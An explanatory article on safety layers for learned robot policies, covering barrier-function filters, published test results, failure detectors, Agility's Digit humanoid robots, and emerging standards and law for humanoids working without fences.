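A robot running a learned policy may not repeat its movements, so a finished program and a worker's familiarity with the robot can do little to prevent accidents. Developers therefore usually put a separate safety layer between the neural network and the motors. Since 2025, researchers have tested several such layers on real and simulated robots.

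### From camera images to motion

A cobot program is a list of positions with speeds and waiting conditions. An engineer can run it, watch every movement and measure the contact forces at the worst points.

Nobody writes such a list for a learned policy. Many developers train these policies by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task perhaps 50 or 200 times while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and movements, and the network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Others use trial and error in simulation, as Agility Robotics did for the controller that moves its humanoid robot Digit, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

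A vision-language-action model also takes a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the red blocks in the box". Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. RT-2 and OpenVLA generate movement commands much as a chatbot generates words. The π series of models adds a separate network that produces continuous motion. According to *FailureSpot* (2026), π0, one of these models, plans 50 small movements at a time, carries out five and then plans again from new images.

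An engineer would have to try every combination of image, joint position and instruction to list all the movements a learned policy could make. Just ten features of a scene with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Many policies also start each plan from random numbers, which the network refines step by step into a movement, so the same scene can lead to different motions on different runs.

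### Policy, filter and safety controller

Usually, the policy proposes a movement, and a conventional software filter checks it against a rule, such as a minimum distance to people, and alters it if necessary. A lower-level safety controller can still stop the arm. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot model, treats the connection to safety-critical lower-level controllers as a requirement. A later survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), found that practical deployments pair learned policies with fixed speed and force limits and zones the robot may not enter.

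The policy has no guarantee, because imitation only reproduces what was in the demonstrations. The filter often has a mathematical proof, but one that depends on assumptions about sensors, motors and people. The safety controller is the only part whose reliability engineers can demonstrate by established methods, for example to PL d, and it covers only simple functions. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, adds that a proof about a filter is evidence about one component, whereas conformity with the standards depends on the whole system in its operating conditions.

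Some researchers would rather train the policy itself to be safe. In one test in *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), extra training on examples labelled safe or unsafe raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%. But about one run in eleven was still unsafe, and Kim and colleagues object that without an external layer, nothing can stop the policy when it meets a situation its training did not cover.

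### A control barrier function in one dimension

Many filters use a control barrier function, a mathematical limit on how quickly a robot may use up its safety margin. Suppose a robot and a person face each other along a straight line. The margin h is the gap d minus the smallest gap allowed:

h = d − d_min

The rule says that the margin may shrink no faster than a constant, α, times the margin itself:

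rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. At worst, it decays exponentially, as h(0) × e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it, so the gap never falls below the minimum.

If the person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r, the margin shrinks at v_h + v_r. Putting this into the rule gives the robot's highest permitted speed:

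v_r ≤ α × (d − d_min) − v_h

If the gap is 1.2 metres, the minimum gap is 0.5 metres, the constant is 2 per second and a person is approaching at 1.0 metre per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 × (1.2 − 0.5) − 1.0 = 0.4 metres per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the filter leaves it unchanged, and if the policy outputs 0.9, the filter cuts it to 0.4. The table shows the limit at other distances.

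| Gap | Margin | Highest approach speed for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 1.1 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0 (stand still) |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | −0.4 m/s (back away) |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s (back away as fast as the person walks) |

On a real arm, the filter applies the rule to several parts at once and searches for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. The simple version above assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which no arm can do.

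Parma and colleagues addressed this in June 2026 by building the ISO 10218 rules for speed and separation monitoring (SSM) into the barrier function. Their margin is the smallest gap that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now, minus a minimum allowed gap. They set the reaction time at 0.15 seconds, the braking rate at 2.5 metres per second squared and the minimum gap at 0.25 metres. In the example above, the person and an arm moving at 0.4 metres per second would close another 0.40 metres during the stop, so the predicted gap is 0.80 metres and the margin is 0.55 metres.

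The researchers mounted a UR10e on a ceiling, tracked 18 points on a person's body with a depth camera and used a radar sensor as a second check. One version of their filter had to keep the arm close to its planned path, and it completed 789 simulated laps. A version without that constraint completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points on its route, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace. The constraint reduced the average error in simulation from 3.8 to 1.4 centimetres.

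The filter recalculated its command 500 times a second. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, it failed to find an answer in time and repeated the previous command. A delay of two thousandths of a second is harmless by itself, but these failures show how far a good research prototype is from the evidence needed for a PL d function. The arm also followed a fixed pick-and-place route, so the paper shows that a filter can apply the SSM rules but not how a learned policy behaves under the filter.

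### Tests near people

Few tests of learned policies have had a person in the room. In the most informative one, reported in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran policies on a real arm in three tasks. In the first, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. In the second, it took blocks from a moving hand, and in the third, it brought a fork with food to a mouth. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and the researchers tried the task on a real person only as a demonstration.

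The filter takes the policy's next few movements and works out everywhere the person could be by the time the arm could stop. If the two could meet, the arm slows or stops along its planned path. For tasks that involve touching, the filter allows contact below an energy limit, which was 0.014 joules for a trapped hand. The force limit in ISO/TS 15066 for blunt contact with a trapped hand works out at about 0.13 joules, roughly nine times the filter's limit.

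| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in an unsafe state without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking blocks from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking blocks from a hand (vision-language-action model) | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

On average, the unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run included at least one violation. With the filter there were none. "Unsafe" meant that the arm could have hit the person too hard if the person had moved in the worst possible way, not that it hit anyone. The filter also enforces the same criterion used for scoring, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. More surprisingly, the filter barely reduced task completion.

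Task success depended on the kind of safety filter. In a sorting task, a control barrier function reduced success to 43%, compared with 80% for braking along the path. The barrier function pushed the arm sideways into positions absent from the policy's demonstrations, and the policy often could not recover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tried to fix this by training on demonstrations that completed each task along several different paths. Under a barrier-function filter, their policies completed up to 90% of runs safely, compared with none for ordinary policies without a filter. Their tests included obstacles but no people.

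In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did include a person, who worked with two humanoid robots running learned policies under a barrier-function filter. The experiment shows that such a system can run, but it does not measure how often the system would fail.

### Simulated hands and measured forces

Most other tests take place in simulation and need a definition of "unsafe". Several research groups have borrowed one from work on cobots. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025), for example, bases its definition on the distance, speed and collision limits in ISO/TS 15066.

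*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models near simulated people and hands holding objects, after training them on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The models ran without a safety filter, so the results reflect the policies alone. In the hardest hand-avoidance test, with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, the best model completed 51% of runs and collided in 10%. A conventional planner given the exact position of everything completed 87% and never collided.

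With a tenth of the training data, the model's collision rate was 12.7%. Each benchmark level had about 150 runs, so the difference is about four collisions and could be due to chance. Many failures were harmless, such as when the arm stopped, wavered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behavior.

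Two other benchmarks measured contact without any people. Fan and colleagues found that 15 policies with success rates above 90% broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. Many of these violations would not hurt anyone, since the rules also cover pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a held one by more than 15 degrees. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) measured only force, in a task that involved pressing a stove button. One policy exceeded 140 newtons, the limit for a trapped hand, in 47 of its 50 successful runs, and another did so in 42 of 49.

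The exact forces depend on how the simulator models hard surfaces. Still, the result is plausible, because the policies had learned to press the button and their success rate didn't depend on how gently they pressed it. The gripper would have pushed just as hard on a finger caught between it and the button.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a safety filter on π0.5, a successor to π0, with an object moving near the arm. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 66% to 27%. In tests on a small real arm, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter clearly helped, but a safety function that allowed collisions in about a quarter of runs would be of little use next to a person.

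### Detecting that a policy is failing

A filter checks where the arm is going, while a failure detector tries to notice when the policy has become unreliable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that looks for images unlike those in training and successive plans that contradict each other. It needs no examples of failures. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) predict the outcome of a proposed movement and estimate its risk before the arm moves. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots.

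Failure detectors are useful because learned policies often fail. FailureSpot monitored three policies, which completed 81%, 61% and 54% of their tasks. The detector scores each moment of a run and sounds an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. FailureSpot sets the threshold using scores from successful runs, so that only a small share of them would cross it.

This method limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. Even limited false alarms can be a burden. At a rate of 5%, a robot that completes 650 cycles a day would stop unnecessarily about 32 times a day. The threshold is valid only while the work resembles the runs used to set it, and *SAFECAST* (2026) is an attempt to keep detectors reliable when the scene or the instruction changes.

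The detectors also detect failed tasks rather than dangerous movements. A policy that presses the stove button with 150 newtons of force has completed its task, so even a perfect failure detector would not flag it.

Another approach is to ask a general vision-language model whether a collision is coming. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests this in simulation by asking models to tell collisions from near misses. Its clips of collisions with people end 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. The arm in the earlier separation example took 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so even a correct warning would often come too late.

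### What the filter does not cover

A safety filter depends on an accurate estimate of where people are. In the barrier-function example, if a person is 1.0 metre away but the sensors measure 1.2, the filter allows 0.4 metres per second when the robot should stand still. Agarwal's filter updated the position of the moving object every quarter of a second. His simulated objects moved at 0.05 metres per second, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.4 metres between updates.

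Agarwal acknowledges that the proof requires a hazard that stays still and exact knowledge of its shape and position, so he presents the reduction in collisions as a measured result and claims no guarantee for moving hazards. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the general point that such guarantees depend on accurate models, good sensing, enough computing time and motors strong enough to carry out the correction.

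Sometimes no safe command exists. For example, if two people approach the robot from opposite sides at 1.0 metre per second and each is 0.9 metres away, the rule requires the robot to back away from both, which is impossible. The programmer decides what the robot does in such cases. Parma and colleagues' filter brakes as hard as it can, whereas Agarwal's prototype carries out the policy's original command.

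The object a robot carries is a second gap. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding, which prevents the end of a long part from sweeping through space the filter treats as empty. It improved collision avoidance in every case, although blocked camera views still limited it. But an object's shape does not show how dangerous it is. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing over a knife, which can be dangerous even if every movement satisfies the distance rule. A language model may recognise a knife, but it is too slow and unreliable to prevent a collision. According to the survey on robot hands, no standard seems to cover how a hand with several fingers can pinch or crush.

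A safety filter can also make the robot's movement harder for workers to understand, because it changes what the policy does for reasons they cannot see. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which someone who knows the task could anticipate, from legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal as it unfolds. They think a single unexplained lunge may matter more to people than many normal runs. Slowing down along the same path is probably easier to understand than swerving, but none of these tests measured whether people could tell what the arm would do next.

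### Do the limits depend on who chooses the motion?

One argument for relying on a separate safety layer is that its limits don't depend on the software controlling the robot. The contact formula has no term for software, and a speed cap applies whether a command came from a programmer or a neural network. The limits exist partly because programmers make mistakes too. An integrator who cannot predict the robot's path can assume the worst contact everywhere, such as the trapped face in the calculation by Zanella and colleagues, without listing the robot's possible movements.

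The opposing argument is that someone chose the limit based on facts about the installation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes the difference between trapped and free contact part of the risk assessment. To tell them apart, the assessor has to know where the arm will go. A policy that reaches behind a fixture for the first time can turn a free contact into a trapped one while the limit stays the same. An unexpectedly heavy part also disrupts collision detection.

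Limits on force and speed also apply to each contact separately and don't restrict the number of contacts. A cobot's integrator can lay out the path so that the arm rarely touches anyone. If a learned policy had the 10% collision rate of the hardest simulated test and ran 650 cycles a day, it would touch someone 65 times a day. No employer would accept that many contacts, even if each one were within the limits.

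A force cap can also conflict with the task. In the SPECOLA test, stopping the arm at 140 newtons would have interrupted 47 of the 50 successful button presses. The owner would then have had a strong reason to raise the cap, even though it was working as intended.

The physical argument for a speed cap is convincing for an arm with a blunt, fixed gripper, known parts and a speed chosen for the worst contact it could make. It fails once the policy can choose its own tools and objects, because the pressure limits do not cover sharp edges at any speed. An integrator could restrict those choices by supplying only approved parts, fixing the payload limit and fencing off places where a hand could be trapped. The cap would then be valid again, but the system would lose much of the flexibility that makes a learned policy attractive.

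## The first humanoid robots to work without fences

As a last resort, the safety layers around learned policies all use a simple computer to stop the arm. A two-legged robot cannot stop as easily, because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. The best-documented attempt to deal with this is Digit, a humanoid robot from the American company Agility Robotics (renamed Agility in March 2026). In late 2023, Digit began lifting plastic bins onto conveyors in a trial for the logistics company GXO. It also works for the bearing maker Schaeffler and Toyota in Canada.

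Most public information about Digit comes from Agility, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), the company has more than $300 million of orders for the next model, Digit 5, and those orders depend on the robot meeting agreed specifications. Agility therefore has strong reasons to present the robot as safe, although it has described some of its own failures.

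### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting the power is usually the safest thing a controller can do to a cobot arm. Springs close the brakes in the joints as soon as the current stops, and the arm stays roughly where it is. Engineers can therefore design the safety system so that any fault, even a broken cable, cuts the power.

A humanoid robot collapses when it loses power. Brakes in every joint would not reliably keep it upright, because a rigid robot on two small feet would topple if it froze in mid-step or while holding a heavy bin out in front.

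Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is about 1.81 metres tall. If it fell like a rigid pole with its weight spread evenly, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, compared with the contact formula's limit of 0.58 metres per second for the example cobot against someone's chest. The fall would release about 1,100 joules, more than 8,000 times the energy at which a squeeze reaches the standard's limit for a trapped hand. From a lean of five degrees, the pole would take about 1.3 seconds to fall. Someone watching could step aside, but someone kneeling with their back to the robot probably could not. A real robot would partly fold at the knees and land closer to its feet, so these figures are on the high side.

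The usual remedy is a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine comes to rest and then cuts the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts it immediately. Digit's motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A humanoid's need to balance weakens the separation between its safety controller and its main software. The safety controller can order a stop, but something has to keep the robot balanced while it stops. If Digit's whole-body controller, a neural network, also controls the stop, then a safe stop depends on the kind of software the safety controller is supposed to guard against. If that network fails, the robot can't stop gently, and people are safe only if they are out of its reach.

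### From a remote button to a computer on board

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's safety design changed after it left the university laboratory, where safety had been "far from a priority". The third generation of its Digit robot had only one safety function, a remote emergency stop, which worked only if somebody was watching, recognised the danger and pressed the button in time.

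Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. If the radio connection between them failed, the robot fell, which created risks the company says it had not accounted for. Engineers normally design machines to stop when they lose a signal, because a machine that cannot receive a stop command is dangerous. That works well for other machines, but this robot weighs about 65 kilograms and fell when it stopped.

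The next version had an onboard safety controller. By spring 2025, it met PL d and could perform a category 1 stop, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). The robot now made a controlled stop if it lost its connection, and staff at the customer's site got a handheld control for stopping it. The PL d rating applies to functions such as triggering the stop. It does not mean that the robot falls less than once in a million hours, since a slippery floor or a balance software error can also cause a fall.

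Agility did not consider this enough to protect people either, and every Digit it has placed with a customer works behind barriers. At a Schaeffler factory, the robot worked behind plexiglass, carrying baskets from a press to a conveyor, and could not detect people. The barriers take up a lot of space, and Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls.

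A barrier does not keep people away from a robot all the time. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Agility reported that Digit moved about 25,000 bins for Schaeffler with roughly 98% operational accuracy. If each of the other 2% needed a person to fix something, people would have stepped in about 500 times. Any fence-free version of Digit therefore has to be safe around someone picking up a dropped bin as well as someone walking past.

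### Digit 5 replaces the barrier with distance

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. The company calls this "cooperative safety" and defines it as sharing a space with people at a safe distance. In cobot-standard terms, this is much closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kilograms, and Agility has not presented it as a robot that can safely bump into people.

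The system has three parts. Neural networks use cameras and other sensors to look for people. Lights and sounds announce that the robot is about to move. An independent onboard safety controller makes the robot avoid the person, stop or sit down. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the response as graded, and Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says it depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. The article adds that only long use in real factories can show how well the system works.

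A humanoid robot can probably avoid a dangerous fall by sitting down before its controller cuts the power, because it is then low and resting on a wide base. Switching off only some of the motors may be an intermediate step. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an executive at a humanoid manufacturer describes a robot that recognises a person in an aisle and powers down parts of itself, and says of the problem, "we have solved it". In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective for Agility's Digit 5. Agility plans to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally from the end of that year.

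The separation distance has to allow for the time the robot takes to sit down. If that were two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres while it sat, plus whatever they covered before the robot detected them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video from Agility in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. With the same two-second delay, a person who came round a corner two metres away would reach the robot before it was down. The robot could stop and stand in place instead, which would remove the danger from its arms and steps but not the danger of a fall.

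One remedy is to add sensors and controls outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and on systems that detect people beyond the range of the robot's own sensors. Cameras on the building could cover blind corners. Jonathan Hurst, one of Agility's founders, says the robot makes safety decisions on board, without a cloud connection, which avoids a repeat of the falls caused by lost communication.

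Tangermann found the robot's retreat "oddly reassuring" and compared it to cowering. Workers may feel the same, much as some American workers felt safer because of the eyes on Baxter's screen. But the gesture is a misleading reason to feel safe, because a robot can sit down every time it detects someone and still often fail to detect people.

### A neural network inside a safety function

Digit 5's safety layer includes a neural network that detects people. If the network misses someone, the safety controller will not respond to that person, even though it is working as designed.

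Engineers normally show that a safety function meets a performance level by analysing hardware faults. They look up how often each component fails dangerously, check whether a second channel would take over, and estimate how many faults the self-tests will catch. In a simplified example, a sensor that fails dangerously once in 100 years of continuous running has about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, just over the limit for PL d. If self-tests catch nine out of ten of these faults and stop the machine in time, the rate falls to about 0.11 per million hours, well within the limit.

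None of this covers a detector that misses a person even though every component is working. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it misses one every 1,000 hours on average, a rate a thousand times the PL d ceiling. To meet that ceiling, it could miss only one approach in ten million. Not every miss would hurt someone, since the robot may be standing still or facing the other way, but not every failed speed cap on a cobot would hurt someone either.

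A camera takes many images a second, but checking more of them does not reliably prevent a detector from missing a person, because the misses are not independent. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a miss, five misses in a row would happen once in ten billion times. But a worker crouching behind a pallet in a jacket the same colour as the boxes is hard to detect in every image, and so is a worker lying on the floor. Engineers can draw a laser scanner's blind areas on a floor plan, but nobody has a similar plan of a neural network's blind spots, which depend on its training data.

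Agility runs its detector on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer. NVIDIA says in its post on Halos, a robot safety platform, that the chip has over 22,000 fault-detection mechanisms and an isolated section with its own power supply and clock. The company rates this section as capable of SIL 3, a class roughly comparable to PL e. These features address hardware faults, but not the risk that the detector misses a person.

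NVIDIA also offers software for cameras mounted in a building, which deals with part of the problem. A monitor checks whether the images are unlike those in the training data, for example because a lamp has gone out or steam covers the lens. If so, the robot goes back to relying on its own sensors. The monitor should help when conditions visibly deteriorate, but it is less likely to help with the crouching worker, because an image of a tidy, well-lit pallet looks ordinary.

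The same software can also switch protection off. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the building's cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the software mutes the forklift's own safety system so that it can work at full speed. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. The forklift would still move because an area appears empty, as the one in Washington State did, and a person the cameras missed would have neither protection. NVIDIA describes this use for forklifts, not for Digit.

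Agility has said that a safety case for such a detector needs measured performance with known limitations, and monitoring after delivery to catch models that get worse as conditions change. Both are sensible, but Agility has not published a miss rate. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. At a trade show in 2025, Digit moved 66 bins an hour, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). If sitting down and getting up again took 20 seconds, 30 false alarms an hour would take up ten minutes, enough time to move 11 bins. Customers would notice that loss long before anyone noticed a slightly higher miss rate.

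### What 65,000 hours can show

Agility reports that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. That is probably strong evidence that the legs are durable, but it is weak evidence about rare dangerous failures, even if we generously assume there were none.

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

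λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

A record of no failures in 65,000 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as 4.6 failures per 100,000 hours. At that rate, Agility would have expected three failures, but would still have had about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. PL d allows at most one failure per million hours, so the record cannot rule out a rate 46 times that limit.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | Upper bound per million hours | Compared with the PL d ceiling |
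|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 46 | 46 times as high |
| 300,000 | 10 | 10 times as high |
| 1 million | 3 | 3 times as high |
| 3 million | 1 | Equal |

The true rate could be far below these bounds. The total is slightly out of date, because Quartz (2026) reported more than 65,000 hours in June, but a few more months of work would not change the conclusion. A single failure would raise the number of hours needed to about 4.7 million.

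A large fleet could reach three million hours. Agility hopes Digit 5 will work more than 20 hours a day. At 20 hours every day of the year, 150 robots would reach that total in about two years and nine months, and 500 robots in about ten months. But they would be working next to people during that time, so people would be exposed to the robots before the hours had shown they were safe. The hours also count as evidence only if the robot stays the same. A retrained detector or a new balance controller could have a different failure rate, so strictly the count would have to start again from zero.

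The more serious problem is that the 65,000 hours logged by earlier Digits provide almost no evidence about Digit 5's most important safety function, detecting people. Those robots worked behind barriers, without person detection, on differently built legs and with a lower payload. Nobody walked up to them in the normal course of work, so those hours included almost no approaches that could test the new detector.

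As Agility could reasonably point out, nobody proves PL d by counting hours, and cobots have never had to. But cobots could rely on the analysis of hardware faults because their safety functions were simple. A learned detector also needs evidence of how often it misses people, and the natural unit for that is the encounter with a person. At ten approaches an hour, three million hours correspond to 30 million encounters. Recorded video and simulation can easily supply large numbers of encounters, but they may not include enough people kneeling, crawling under racks or carrying a box in front of their face.

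### Standards and law still in preparation

Companies are about to sell humanoid robots for work without fences before the rules for them exist. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Four documents matter most for a robot like Digit 5.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
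| ISO 25785-1 | Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots | Experts still writing it in late 2026 |
| ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 | American technical report on the same kind of robot | Experts still writing it in mid-2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Use of AI in safety functions | Not yet published in mid-2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the European Union | In force, applies from January 2027 |

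ISO 25785-1 would fill the gap in standards for dynamically stable robots. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Automation World in July 2025 that ISO had accepted the proposal and that she expected a finished standard within four years. That could be as late as 2029, well after the planned general sale of Digit 5. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) still described the international standards for humanoids as under development. The American technical report should arrive alongside it, but technical reports give guidance, not binding requirements.

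TS 22440 is the document that most directly addresses the problem of a detector failing to notice a person. Until it is published, manufacturers can use an older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Agility is having its detector inspected against that report at a laboratory owned by NVIDIA, and an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland then decides on final certification. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA is assessing how a customer uses NVIDIA's own product, so the independent body's examination matters more.

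The companies also help write the rules. Agility leads projects in the groups behind ISO 25785-1 and the American report, and NVIDIA heads the work on TS 22440. They know more than almost anyone about how these machines fail, but they also benefit if the standards accept the kind of evidence they already have.

European law will cover safety systems that use machine learning before the standards do. The Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers assess most products themselves, but an independent body must always examine some, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such a system built in. The regulation also prohibits changes to a safety function's settings that could create a hazard, whether the operator makes them or the machine does while it learns. Software that makes safety decisions must record them,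 and the manufacturer must keep the data available for a year.

It is debatable whether Digit 5's detector counts as self-evolving. If Agility trains the network and then freezes it, the detector does not change at the customer's site. But the preamble to the Regulation exempts systems that cannot learn and only carry out programmed functions, and a trained neural network does not fit that description well. The question will matter soon because Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027. The Regulation sets no limit on how often a detector may miss a person, so even in a compulsory examination, the examiner would have to decide what miss rate is acceptable.

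Frequent retraining will be hard to reconcile with this kind of approval. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services for AI, argues that a trustworthy robot maker feeds every surprise and failure back into training. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it is plausible because the first training set lacks rare situations. A certifier, however, examines one version and expects the manufacturer to sell that version. A manufacturer could collect failures continuously and release a new detector only once or twice a year, after testing it on every earlier failure, but between releases its robots would keep making mistakes it already knew about.

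### Other makers and a disputed dismissal

Digit's maker has published an unusual amount about it. Sellers reports figures from the market researcher IDC that put humanoid shipments at almost 25,000 in the first half of 2026, with Chinese companies building about 95% of them. About 30% went into real work, which would be some 7,500 robots. The rest went mainly to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data collection, often in places with many visitors and no production line to organise safety around.

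The factory deployments look much like Digit's. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired them. BMW is now testing a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics in Leipzig. Sellers notes that each of these deployments covers a single task in one controlled area. Tesla has started building its Optimus robot on a production line in California and expects to sell it to other companies around the end of 2027. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is covering its robot with a skin that senses contact and nearby objects, which could detect people the cameras miss. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

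Figure also faces the most direct public accusation about humanoid safety. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the company, sued it in federal court in California. He alleges that he warned managers that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep into a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most explicit complaints. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and calls his allegations false.

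Gruendel's claim about force is at least physically plausible, since a strong arm with no force limit can injure someone badly, and a robot behind a barrier does not need such a limit. The claim about the dismissal, if true, matters more for oversight. Before a humanoid reaches a customer, nobody outside the company has seen it fail, and the company's own employees measure how hard it hits. Impact measurements like those for cobots could test the claim about force if either side published them.
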